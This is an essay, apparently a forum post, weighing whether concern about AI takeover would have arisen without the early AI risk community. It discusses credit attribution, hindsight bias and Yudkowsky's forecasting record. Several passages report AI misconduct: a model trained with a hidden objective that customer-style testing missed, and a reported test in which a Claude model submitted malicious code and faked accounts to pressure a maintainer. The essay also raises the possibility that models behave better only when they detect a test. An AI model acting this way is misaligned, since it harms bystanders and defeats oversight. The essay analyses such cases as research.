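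Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book. It quoted a passage about people who come to depend so heavily on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy found the reasoning troubling, and was more troubled to learn that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy then read Moravec, and published his warning in April 2000, three months before the Singularity Institute opened.

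Joy therefore reached the worry without help from the early risk community, and it took him less than two years. He also wondered why the science fiction he grew up with had not alarmed him sooner. Part of his answer was that people accept new technology too readily. He also explained that software had always seemed to him so fragile, and so clearly unable to think, that he expected intelligent machines only in the very far future. In 1999 a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules was now practical, and he concluded that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful. He began to worry when he came to expect intelligent machines sooner, as Hinton did much later.

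What Joy did next gives the default claim less support. His main fear was self-replication, which he saw in robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology alike, and he wanted to limit access to dangerous knowledge. *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006) reports that his venture capital firm had just announced a $200 million initiative for defence against biological attack and preparation for pandemics. This was a sensible use of the money, but it means that a rich and famous computer scientist who had independently concluded that robots might replace humanity put his effort into biological threats. Nobody seems to have started a research programme on controlling AI because of his essay.

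### China's concern came late

The Chinese government is the most powerful institution that might have reached the concern independently. At the 2026 World AI Forum, President Xi Jinping said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI compiled that memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so we can't use it to judge how typical such statements are. A framework that China's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025 is better evidence. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find that the framework shows growing concern about loss of control and about people abusing openly released models.

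Chinese officials are unlikely to have taken their concern about AI risk from LessWrong, and the ruling party's dislike of losing control gives it its own reasons to take an interest. But the timing makes it hard to establish that the concern arose independently. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, places the shift in the two years before August 2024, after leading Western scientists had been giving warnings for many years. Those two years included the release of ChatGPT, the open letter asking for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, still described Chinese attitudes as possibly at a turning point that September.

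Some of the Chinese scientists who warned about AI had clear links to the Western debate. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement on extinction. According to MIRI, he told the UN Security Council in July of that year that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Computer scientists at Peking University have written that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. "Intelligence explosion" is Good's phrase, and Bostrom has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" The Peking University scientists probably drew their wording from this work, though they may have arrived at it independently.

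Such scientists can influence policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that the views of leading intellectuals help inspire and shape Chinese policy, and that it doesn't all originate with Xi. Western arguments could plausibly reach Chinese officials through these scientists, though nobody has traced this route in detail.

If China did come to worry about loss of control independently, it did so between about 2022 and 2025, once language models had become impressive. Hinton and Bengio reversed their views in the same period. These cases suggest that without an early risk community, powerful people would have started taking this risk seriously in the mid-2020s rather than the mid-2010s.

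### What companies would have built anyway

Customers might have forced companies to work on safety even if no scientist or official had worried about it. Russell makes a good argument for this commercial part of the default claim in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, the slides for a talk published by the Future of Life Institute. He is optimistic partly because even machines less intelligent than people will need to share human values to work among them. People won't buy a household robot that might cook their cat. A company that gets a robot with limited abilities to share human values learns something about how to do the same for a more capable one.

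Reinforcement learning from human feedback turned out to be good for business, so companies would very likely have found it or something like it. In the alternative history, companies probably would not have paid for all the human ratings at first, but they are using the technique by 2026.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, is harder to explain by commercial demand. If customers' dislike of black boxes were enough to justify funding it, every large AI company would do a lot of it. An EA Forum reader roughly counted other researchers' citations of each company's recent interpretability work. The reader expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to rank above OpenAI, and OpenAI far above everyone else, on almost any definition. The count came from a quick search, and Google has a large research staff that publishes on many subjects. Still, all these companies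 have customers, and the ones that do the most interpretability research have founders who worried about AI risk before they had anything to sell.

More importantly, a company's ordinary reasons for caution fit some failures much better than others. If a chatbot insults customers, it does so often and in public, and its maker loses money but can correct the program the next day. Loss of control over an AI, by contrast, might never happen in testing, and the company might not be able to correct it afterwards. Most of the harm would also fall on people who never bought the product. The company would lose no more money if its AI killed everyone than if it went bankrupt, so its shareholders have no financial reason to treat extinction as worse than bankruptcy.

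An AI with hidden aims is especially likely to pass product testing. In one auditing exercise that EA Forum readers discussed, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's inner workings and training data. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. The exercise was artificial, since the researchers had planted the objective, but most product testing resembles what the fourth team did.

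Competition also rewards speed. Russell told GiveWell in 2014 that marginal improvements in AI could be worth billions of dollars, and that regulation might struggle to keep up with a race to use the technology. Joy wrote in 2000 that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers" of the new technologies.

Governments might have made up for this, but they could have focused on other issues. The EA Forum commenter who argued for the default claim noted that Australia's official statements about its planned AI safety institute were mostly about faked pornography and jobs, and took this as a sign that the institute would have happened without the safety movement. That may be right, but an institute focused on those issues is not evidence that governments would have come to worry about machine takeover on their own.

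Without that community, companies would probably still have built reliable assistants, some tools for looking inside them and a good deal of monitoring. Much of that would have been useful for controlling more powerful systems. But they would have been much less likely to ask whether a model was only pretending to behave, at least until one of their own models caused them serious trouble, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

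### Isn't this how science usually works?

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that this is the normal pattern in science. He thought that once the ingredients of a discovery are widely available, several people will put them together, and if one of them had died young, another would have done it. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and the rest had more.

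The ideas behind AI risk fit Merton's pattern fairly well. Von Neumann nearly reached the idea of an intelligence explosion before Good did. Omohundro argued that a chess program would try to acquire resources. In their textbook, Russell and Norvig credit the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with much the same idea, that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

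But even discoveries that several people are bound to make can come late. In about a third of Merton's cases, ten years or more separated the discoverers. The early risk community might have gained roughly ten years.

His sample also consists of discoveries that somebody did repeat, so we can't use it to estimate how many would have waited indefinitely. Merton thought that most discoveries made by only one person were ones that others would have made too if early publication hadn't stopped them. He had some evidence, since scientists often abandon work when a rival publishes it first. But it's hard to imagine what would refute the claim in any particular case.

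The most important limit is that Merton studied discoveries, not decisions about what to prioritize. Mathematicians who rediscover calculus can check that it works. Someone who rediscovers the danger of AI still has to decide whether to spend a career on it, with no test to settle the matter and with colleagues who may laugh. Minsky thought of the Riemann hypothesis scenario and went on building AI. Multiple discovery is a good reason to believe that somebody else would have had Omohundro's idea, but it doesn't give much reason to believe that they would have founded MIRI.

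### Two ways to divide the credit

Suppose that either of two groups would have been enough to make AI risk a central concern: the early risk community, or the people who would have become alarmed at what AI could do. Both groups exist, and the concern becomes central.

The simplest measure of a group's causal credit is how much the outcome would have changed without that group. If we write 1 for "the concern becomes central" and 0 for "it doesn't", the early community's effect is 1 − 1 = 0, because the latecomers would have made the concern central on their own. By the same reasoning, the latecomers' effect is also 0. On this measure, neither group gets any credit, even though both worked to bring about something important that did happen.

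The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different method in 1953. It imagines the groups arriving one at a time, gives each the difference it makes when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

- If the early community arrives first, it adds 1 and the latecomers add 0.
- If the latecomers arrive first, they add 1 and the early community adds 0.

The early community's share is (1 + 0)/2 = ½, and the latecomers' share is (0 + 1)/2 = ½.

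The method also works when a group might have failed. Suppose the latecomers alone had a 70% chance of succeeding, while the early community was certain to succeed. The early community adds 1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. The latecomers get (0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.35. The simple measure gives the early community 0.3 and the latecomers nothing.

Shapley values have their own oddities. They give each of the two groups half the credit whether both were needed or either would have been enough. The shares also depend on how we count the groups. If we split the latecomers into worried scientists and worried companies, and any one of the three groups would have been enough, the early community's share falls from a half to a third, although what happened is the same.

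Each measure suits a different purpose. A donor deciding whether to fund something needs to know what will happen otherwise, and should use the simple measure. The Shapley value is fairer for judging afterward who deserves credit, since a method under which nobody gets credit for a success is clearly inadequate for that purpose. Defenders of the default claim who say that the early community deserves no credit because others would have done the job are judging credit by the measure suited to funding decisions.

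### What is a head start worth?

Both calculations treat the outcome as something that either happens or doesn't. The concern would probably have arisen eventually, so measuring credit by how many years earlier it arose is more realistic.

If serious work on controlling AI began in 2015, with the first academic grants, and would otherwise have begun when language models became alarming, in about 2023, then the early risk community gave that work a head start of roughly eight years. The community probably also hastened AI itself, by between six months and three years if the guesses on LessWrong are about right. This doesn't reduce the head start, because slower progress would have delayed both the alarming models and the dangerous ones. If both had come two years later, people would have had the same interval between alarm and danger, and the early community would still have added eight years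 to it.

The cancellation fails if progress after the alarm would have been faster without the early community, as in the alternative history. The interval would then be shorter, and the head start would be worth more than eight years. It would be worth less if Russell would have gathered a group of worried academics by about 2017 without anybody's help, which is quite possible.

How much a head start matters depends on how far away AGI is. Suppose, for illustration, that people begin with no idea how to control AGI, and that every ten years of work halves their chance of failure. After *t* years of work, the chance of failure is 2^(−t/10). The table compares starting now with starting five years from now.

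| AGI arrives in | Chance of failure if work starts in five years | Chance of failure if work starts now | Gain from the head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 71% | 50% | 21 percentage points |
| 50 years | 4.4% | 3.1% | 1.3 percentage points |

The same five years are worth 16 times as much if AGI is ten years away as they are if it is fifty years away. They double the time for work in the first case and add about a ninth in the second. The halving rule is invented, but the result will be similar under any rule in which each extra year of work helps less than the one before.

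This way of counting can also mislead, because a group's head start looks more valuable if the group also brings AGI closer. Suppose that without the group, AGI would have been 50 years away and work on control would have started in five years, giving a 4.4% chance of failure. If the group starts the work now but also brings AGI forward to ten years away, the chance of failure rises to 50%. Its five-year head start would be worth 21 percentage points, even though the world would have been far safer without the group. No published guess of how much the early community hastened AI is close to 40 years.

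## Does being early show good judgement?

Someone can get work on a real danger started earlier without having judged the danger well, like the television host whose coin toss persuaded a rich viewer to pay for safety research. A valuable head start therefore wouldn't show whether the early risk community reasoned well or got lucky. A correct call is evidence of good judgement only to the extent that good judges were more likely to make it than poor ones. We learn nothing about a forecaster from a correct prediction that it will snow in Norway next winter, because good and poor forecasters would both make it.

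### How much does a correct call prove?

Suppose we know nothing about a group, so we give it an even chance of having good judgement. It then makes a call that turns out to be correct. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has good judgement becomes g/(g + p), where g is the chance that a group with good judgement would have made the call and p is the chance that a group with poor judgement would have.

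| Case | Good judges make the call | Poor judges make the call | Chance of good judgement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone gets there (the default case) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Good judges are twice as likely to | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Few good judges and hardly any poor ones do | 0.2 | 0.01 | 95% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but the third case is closer to 2005 than the default case is. Even in 2010 only about ten people worked mainly on AI risk, and most of the experts at Asilomar in 2009 were sceptical. The third case's 0.2 is still far too high for good judges. Russell and Karnofsky had both thought about the danger by 2010, and neither yet treated it as urgent. The true figure for 2005 was probably well below 1% for both good and poor judges.

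Such low figures can still give any of these results, because only the ratio matters. Likelihoods of 0.002 and 0.0001 also give 95%, while 0.002 and 0.001 give 67%. Poor judges could even be more likely than good ones to hold the belief. Someone who feared machine takeover in 2005 more than war or disease might have thought about it unusually carefully or just liked dramatic ideas. If poor judges were twice as likely to hold such a belief, a group that held it would have only a 33% chance of good judgement, even though the belief turned out to be correct.

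The small number of early believers is a good reason to reject the claim that prioritising AI risk was a default conclusion, but we can't tell from it whether they were wise. For that we need to look at their reasons and what else they predicted.

The answer also depends on which prediction we are judging. Kurzweil and Moravec also said that AI would become enormously powerful, and they have turned out to be right. Far fewer people said that losing control of AI was one of the century's greatest dangers, and we don't yet know whether they were right.

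### Some group was likely to be right

Many groups warn about many dangers, and after one danger becomes prominent, people look back and find whoever warned about it. Suppose that 20 groups each pick one of 20 dangers at random, and only one danger turns out to be real. Any group that picked it will look farsighted, although it only guessed. The chance that at least one group picked it is 1 − (19/20)²⁰, or about 64%. With 50 groups, the chance is about 92%.

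This is a reason not to start by assuming that a group is as likely as not to have good judgement. If only one in 20 of the groups that issue dramatic warnings has good judgement, a correct call that those groups were twice as likely as the others to make raises the chance that a group has good judgement from 5% to about 10%. If they were 20 times as likely to make it, the chance rises to 51%.

One in 20 may not be far off for professional futurists. The programmer Dan Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, checked those whose predictions were old enough to judge, and found that all of them had poor records. He scored Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10%. Kurzweil has claimed 86%, and Luu's 7% comes from a list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited to support that claim. The vagueness of the predictions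 clearly explains much of the gap between the two scores.

Long-range forecasting isn't hopeless, though. In a retrospective study of 435 forecasts, Mullins found that every method beat uninformed guessing and that analysing trends worked better than asking experts for their opinions.

Members of the early risk community compared several dangers, and some of them moved from nanotechnology to AI. This makes it less likely that their choice of AI was a lucky guess, but those who moved had first picked a different danger.

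### A journalist who changed his mind

In 2015 Dylan Matthews went to his first big EA conference. He had written about people who took well-paid jobs so they could give more to global health charities, and he thought of the movement as mainly about mosquito nets and better conditions for farmed animals. He was surprised that most people there wanted to talk about AI risk. Bostrom, Russell and Musk discussed AI takeover on the main panel.

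After the conference, Matthews wrote in Vox that he worried speculation about a technology that didn't exist would distract the movement from the world's poorest people. Most of the EAs he knew thought the article was very bad, and the organisers stopped putting the conference on the record for journalists.

Eleven years later, Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He had met three people who had bet their careers on AI becoming hugely important, and he had thought it a bad bet. Chris Olah, now at Anthropic, more or less founded interpretability research. Amanda Askell, then working on a philosophy doctorate, later shaped Claude's personality. Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, founded the AI safety group Redwood Research.

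He blames two habits of thought. First, he assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream institutions would already have responded, with computer scientists issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and insurers preparing for a shock. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or have less reason to try. Second, he disliked anything that sounded like futurism. He saw himself as a "grumpy empiricist" who could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them. In the summer of 2015 nobody had yet invented the transformer or founded OpenAI, so the case for powerful AI had to rest largely on abstract argument, which he distrusted.

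Matthews's account is credible because it reflects badly on him and because he wrote down his doubts at the time. He was an intelligent, well-informed journalist who already liked the movement, and he rejected the case after hearing it from its best advocates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the priority was obvious. However, he now works for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), a major funder of AI safety work. He also names the people he met who became famous, and says he doesn't remember everyone. Askell and Shlegeris hadn't yet switched to AI safety full-time in 2015, so they weren't especially early.

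Matthews's old habits may not have been so bad, either. A journalist who dismisses all 20 dangers in the example above is right about 19 of them. But one missed catastrophe can do more harm than 19 false alarms, so a rule that is usually right can still be a poor guide to what deserves attention. Matthews seems to have drawn roughly this lesson. He says that in 2015 he should have been open to the possibility, as the community was. He doesn't say he should have accepted its exact views, since its members disagreed with each other.

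### Yudkowsky's other predictions

Matthews also says that he now trusts this community much more in general. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had argued against giving that kind of trust to Yudkowsky, one of its founders. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) responded to Yudkowsky's announcement that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel agreed that the danger deserved extremely serious attention, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent. But he thought readers were giving Yudkowsky's estimate too much weight because of who Yudkowsky was.

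His clearest example is nanotechnology. In 1999, Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would kill everyone and expected it "no later than 2010". In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The Singularity Institute began designing a programming language, Flare, for this AI. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could, but this work seems to have had little influence on later AI.

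Garfinkel's next example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and writing a program that could improve itself and would soon take over the world. He didn't think the program would need much computing power. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and what Hanson called content, roughly what we now call data. Modern AI needs enormous amounts of both, so Hanson was closer on this point. But Hanson also made a bad mistake in praising Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by having people enter facts and rules by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

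Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky was too confident in his arguments for AI risk. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, and his case relied heavily on the assumption that AI's abilities would jump very suddenly. Many researchers who share his worry have since dropped that assumption. They may be right to worry for other reasons, but that doesn't justify his confidence at the time.

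Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and admitted that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky was about 20 in 1999, and he asks readers of his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. But Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky has explained at length why he was slow to see that AI was dangerous without publicly addressing his habit of making confident, dramatic predictions. Luu found that better forecasters learn from their past errors, which poor forecasters rarely examine seriously.

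After a long argument in the comments, Garfinkel corrected parts of his post. He said he should have either defended his claim about how much to trust Yudkowsky or dropped it, because a list of bad predictions can't settle that question. He also said he should have explained that he chose the predictions that came to mind after reading old documents, and that he might have left out an example about a technical argument, because other researchers had shown him a more favourable reading of it. But he stood by the nanotechnology example. He noted that plenty of young people write foolish essays, but very few start an organisation because they are convinced that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade.

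He also stood by the point that pioneers needn't be reliable. The first person to take an idea seriously may be someone who needed less evidence than everyone else. Suppose that five equally able people look at the same faint signs of danger in 2000 and put the risk at 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 40%, and that anyone above 20% starts an institute. The founder will be the one with the highest estimate, although nothing makes that estimate better than the others. If the danger turns out to be real, the founder will look like the best judge of the five, even though 10% might still have been the best estimate on the evidence available in 2000.

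### The Extropians and the neural networks

Yudkowsky's optimism about dates was common in the circles he came from. The Extropians, technological enthusiasts who argued online in the 1990s, included Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) describes being constantly surprised, while reading their archive, by how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk they had already covered in 1996.

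Their forecasts were much worse. In 1995 the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others estimated when people would be able to live indefinitely and when self-reproducing machines would eat asteroids. Matthews cites the group's record as an example of speculation going badly wrong. In a 1993 forecast preserved by Elon University, Drexler expected that around 2015 devices would shrink to the size of molecules and a million 1993 supercomputers could fit in a pocket. A good phone in 2015 was roughly as powerful as a few of those supercomputers, so he was right about the direction but off by a factor of several hundred thousand.

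The Extropians also backed many technologies at once. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, lists space development, life extension, "smart drugs" and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) alongside AI. AI has made far more progress than the others. A group that backs every exciting technology will be early on whichever one succeeds, so it deserves less credit for AI than a group that picked AI alone. A founder of the Extropy Institute has defended its record in a comment at Roots of Progress, pointing out that people now call many of its ideas prophetic and crediting several members with creating Bitcoin. Nobody has established who created Bitcoin. The founder's list of successes also has the same weakness as Garfinkel's list of failures.

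The early risk community also mostly failed to foresee the technology that produced today's AI. When Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks in 2008, their best-known successes were on tasks like recognising handwritten digits. He and most LessWrong readers who looked into them thought they were a very distant prospect. Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, was an exception, and he based his forecast for the mid-2020s partly on the growth of computing power, which worked well. He was also excited by new discoveries about the brain, but most of them had little to do with today's AI.

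Yudkowsky's main objection to neural networks was that nobody would be able to see what they were doing, so they would be very hard to trust with great power. He was too pessimistic about how soon they would work, but researchers still can't fully explain what happens inside them. So he correctly identified a reason to worry about neural networks, even though he didn't expect them to succeed.

### How hard was it to think of?

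Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought that Garfinkel's post used the wrong standard. He argued that people can avoid getting big claims wrong by never making any, so anyone breaking new ground will have a mixed record. He thought that readers underrated Yudkowsky because, in hindsight, they could not easily see how hard it was to invent the arguments for AI risk, or how many foolish things they would have said in his place. As evidence, he noted that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade.

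That last point is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky helped create the community that many effective altruists came from, so their agreement partly reflects his influence. Wiener and Good had also published important parts of some of the arguments before he was born. But Ngo is right that hindsight distorts our view of what was obvious, and psychologists have measured this effect.

The best-known experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). *Hindsight bias*, an essay on LessWrong, describes one in which five groups of students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They estimated how likely they would have thought each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Four groups first heard that one of these had happened, a different one for each group.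 The fifth heard nothing about the outcome.

Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory about a 34% chance. Those who had heard that the British won gave it 57%. For a stalemate with a peace settlement, the estimate was 12% among students who didn't know the outcome and 27% among those told it had happened. At most one of the four reported outcomes could have been true, but each report made its outcome seem more likely. Hearing an outcome also changed which facts in the story the students considered relevant.

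Two further experiments by Fischhoff bear on the default claim. He asked people who knew an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they overestimated what they would have known. When he asked them what other people had known without being told the outcome, they overestimated that too. Someone in 2026 who tries to say what an ordinary informed person would have concluded in 2005 is doing almost the same task.

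Later research suggests that people can sometimes correct for this. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome gave it 59% on average, then 49% when the researchers told them to judge it as if they didn't know. The bias also takes different forms. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that people remembered expecting an outcome more than they had, but rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable once it had happened.

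Hindsight makes a correct call look less impressive in the calculation with good and poor judges. Suppose the true likelihood of a correct call was 0.2 for good judges and 0.01 for poor ones, and that knowing the outcome adds 15 percentage points to each estimate, as it did for the peace settlement. The estimates become 0.35 and 0.16, and the chance that the group had good judgement falls from 95% to 69%, although nothing about the group has changed.

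The best remedy for hindsight is to rely on what people wrote before they knew the outcome. The Asilomar report and Matthews's Vox article are much better evidence of what seemed obvious than anyone's memory. But old documents also count against the early risk community, because they include the forecast of nanotechnology by 2010. Hindsight can also make the community's reasons look better than they were, since we notice the arguments that fit what happened and forget those that didn't, such as the one about the basement.

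### What had come true by late 2026?

The early risk community was right that AI would become extremely powerful. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the problem in Minsky's scenario, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Claude did not try to take over the Earth's resources to do it. Minsky's thought experiment was not a forecast about this problem, but the episode fairly represents the record so far, because AI has become as capable as the community expected without causing the catastrophe it feared.

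AI models have misbehaved on a smaller scale, and some of that misconduct looks a lot like what the community warned about. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no harm resulted. In replays of the scenario, the model attacked just as often when researchers told it that its target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, its answers often described the attack as harmful.

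This supports one of the community's central claims, that a machine can understand what people value and still act against it. But the machine misbehaved while it was still weak enough for people to catch it, so this wasn't a treacherous turn. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same test, and their output more often stated that they were being tested. They may behave better in general, or only when they detect signs of a test.

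The community's most important prediction was catastrophe, which has not happened. This is only weak evidence against the community, because most of its members expected disaster only after AI had become far more capable than people. The absence of a catastrophe by 2026 barely weakens a forecast that gave a 10% chance of one by 2100. Yudkowsky's early predicted dates were wrong, and AI has not advanced in one sudden leap made by a small, isolated project. The period in which Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence would arrive runs until 2030.

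One forecast allows a direct comparison. In 2021 Yudkowsky argued online with Christiano, who expected AI to improve more gradually, about how to test their views. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything. Yudkowsky found it hard to choose a question because he expected business as usual until the world suddenly began to end, so their near-term predictions would often be the same. They eventually settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. This is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since his probability was twice Christiano's, the same ratio as in the second line of the table, but both men had thought that it probably wouldn't happen.

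### Does the credit carry over to today's forecasts?

The early AI risk community was right about AI's importance, which gives it some claim to be heard on what comes next. Matthews says that in 2015 he would have dismissed outright any forecast that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year. He is still extremely sceptical, but he now listens to the argument. This seems sensible given the community's record, and listening takes little effort.

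Matthews also points to more recent forecasts, which are easier to check. At the end of 2024 Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of the wider EA and AI risk community, made predictions for AI in 2025 that he calls very accurate. Their main mistake was to underestimate AI companies' revenue. Also in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. When Matthews wrote, investment was on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion, at least 25% more.

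These are good forecasts, and a better guide to the next few years than anything from 1999. But Cotra, Wildeford and Aschenbrenner weren't among the people who set the priority before 2014, so their success is weak evidence about whether that group judged well. Forecasting whether people can control a superintelligence is also quite different from forecasting next year's investment, because there is no trend to extend and nobody has a record of getting such questions right.

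Someone who trusts the community also has to decide which of its members to believe. Garfinkel and Yudkowsky both took AI risk seriously long before most people did. Yet Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe at a few per cent and Yudkowsky put it near certainty, so at least one of them is badly wrong.

Ngo discounted Yudkowsky's confidence but still took his general outlook seriously. In the thread under Garfinkel's post, Ngo considered an organisation whose work is useful only if a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are true. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims a 90% chance and Ngo gives them 10%. Ngo first halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% to correct for overconfidence. He then gives the corrected figure 30% of the weight and his own figure 70%, which comes to 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. Deferring this much to Yudkowsky roughly doubles the organisation's estimated value.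 Ngo thought a factor of two rarely decides whether a grant in such an uncertain field is worth making.

Another commenter replied that other choices depend much more on the exact number. If AI has a 95% chance of killing everyone, work against an extinction-level pandemic can save the future in at most one case in 20, because AI destroys it in the other 19. If the chance is 5%, AI destroys the future in only one case in 20. A donor choosing between AI and pandemics would therefore value the pandemic work 19 times as highly at 5% as at 95%. The donor can't infer which figure to use from the early risk community's success in spotting AI's importance, because someone who believed either one would have called AI important.
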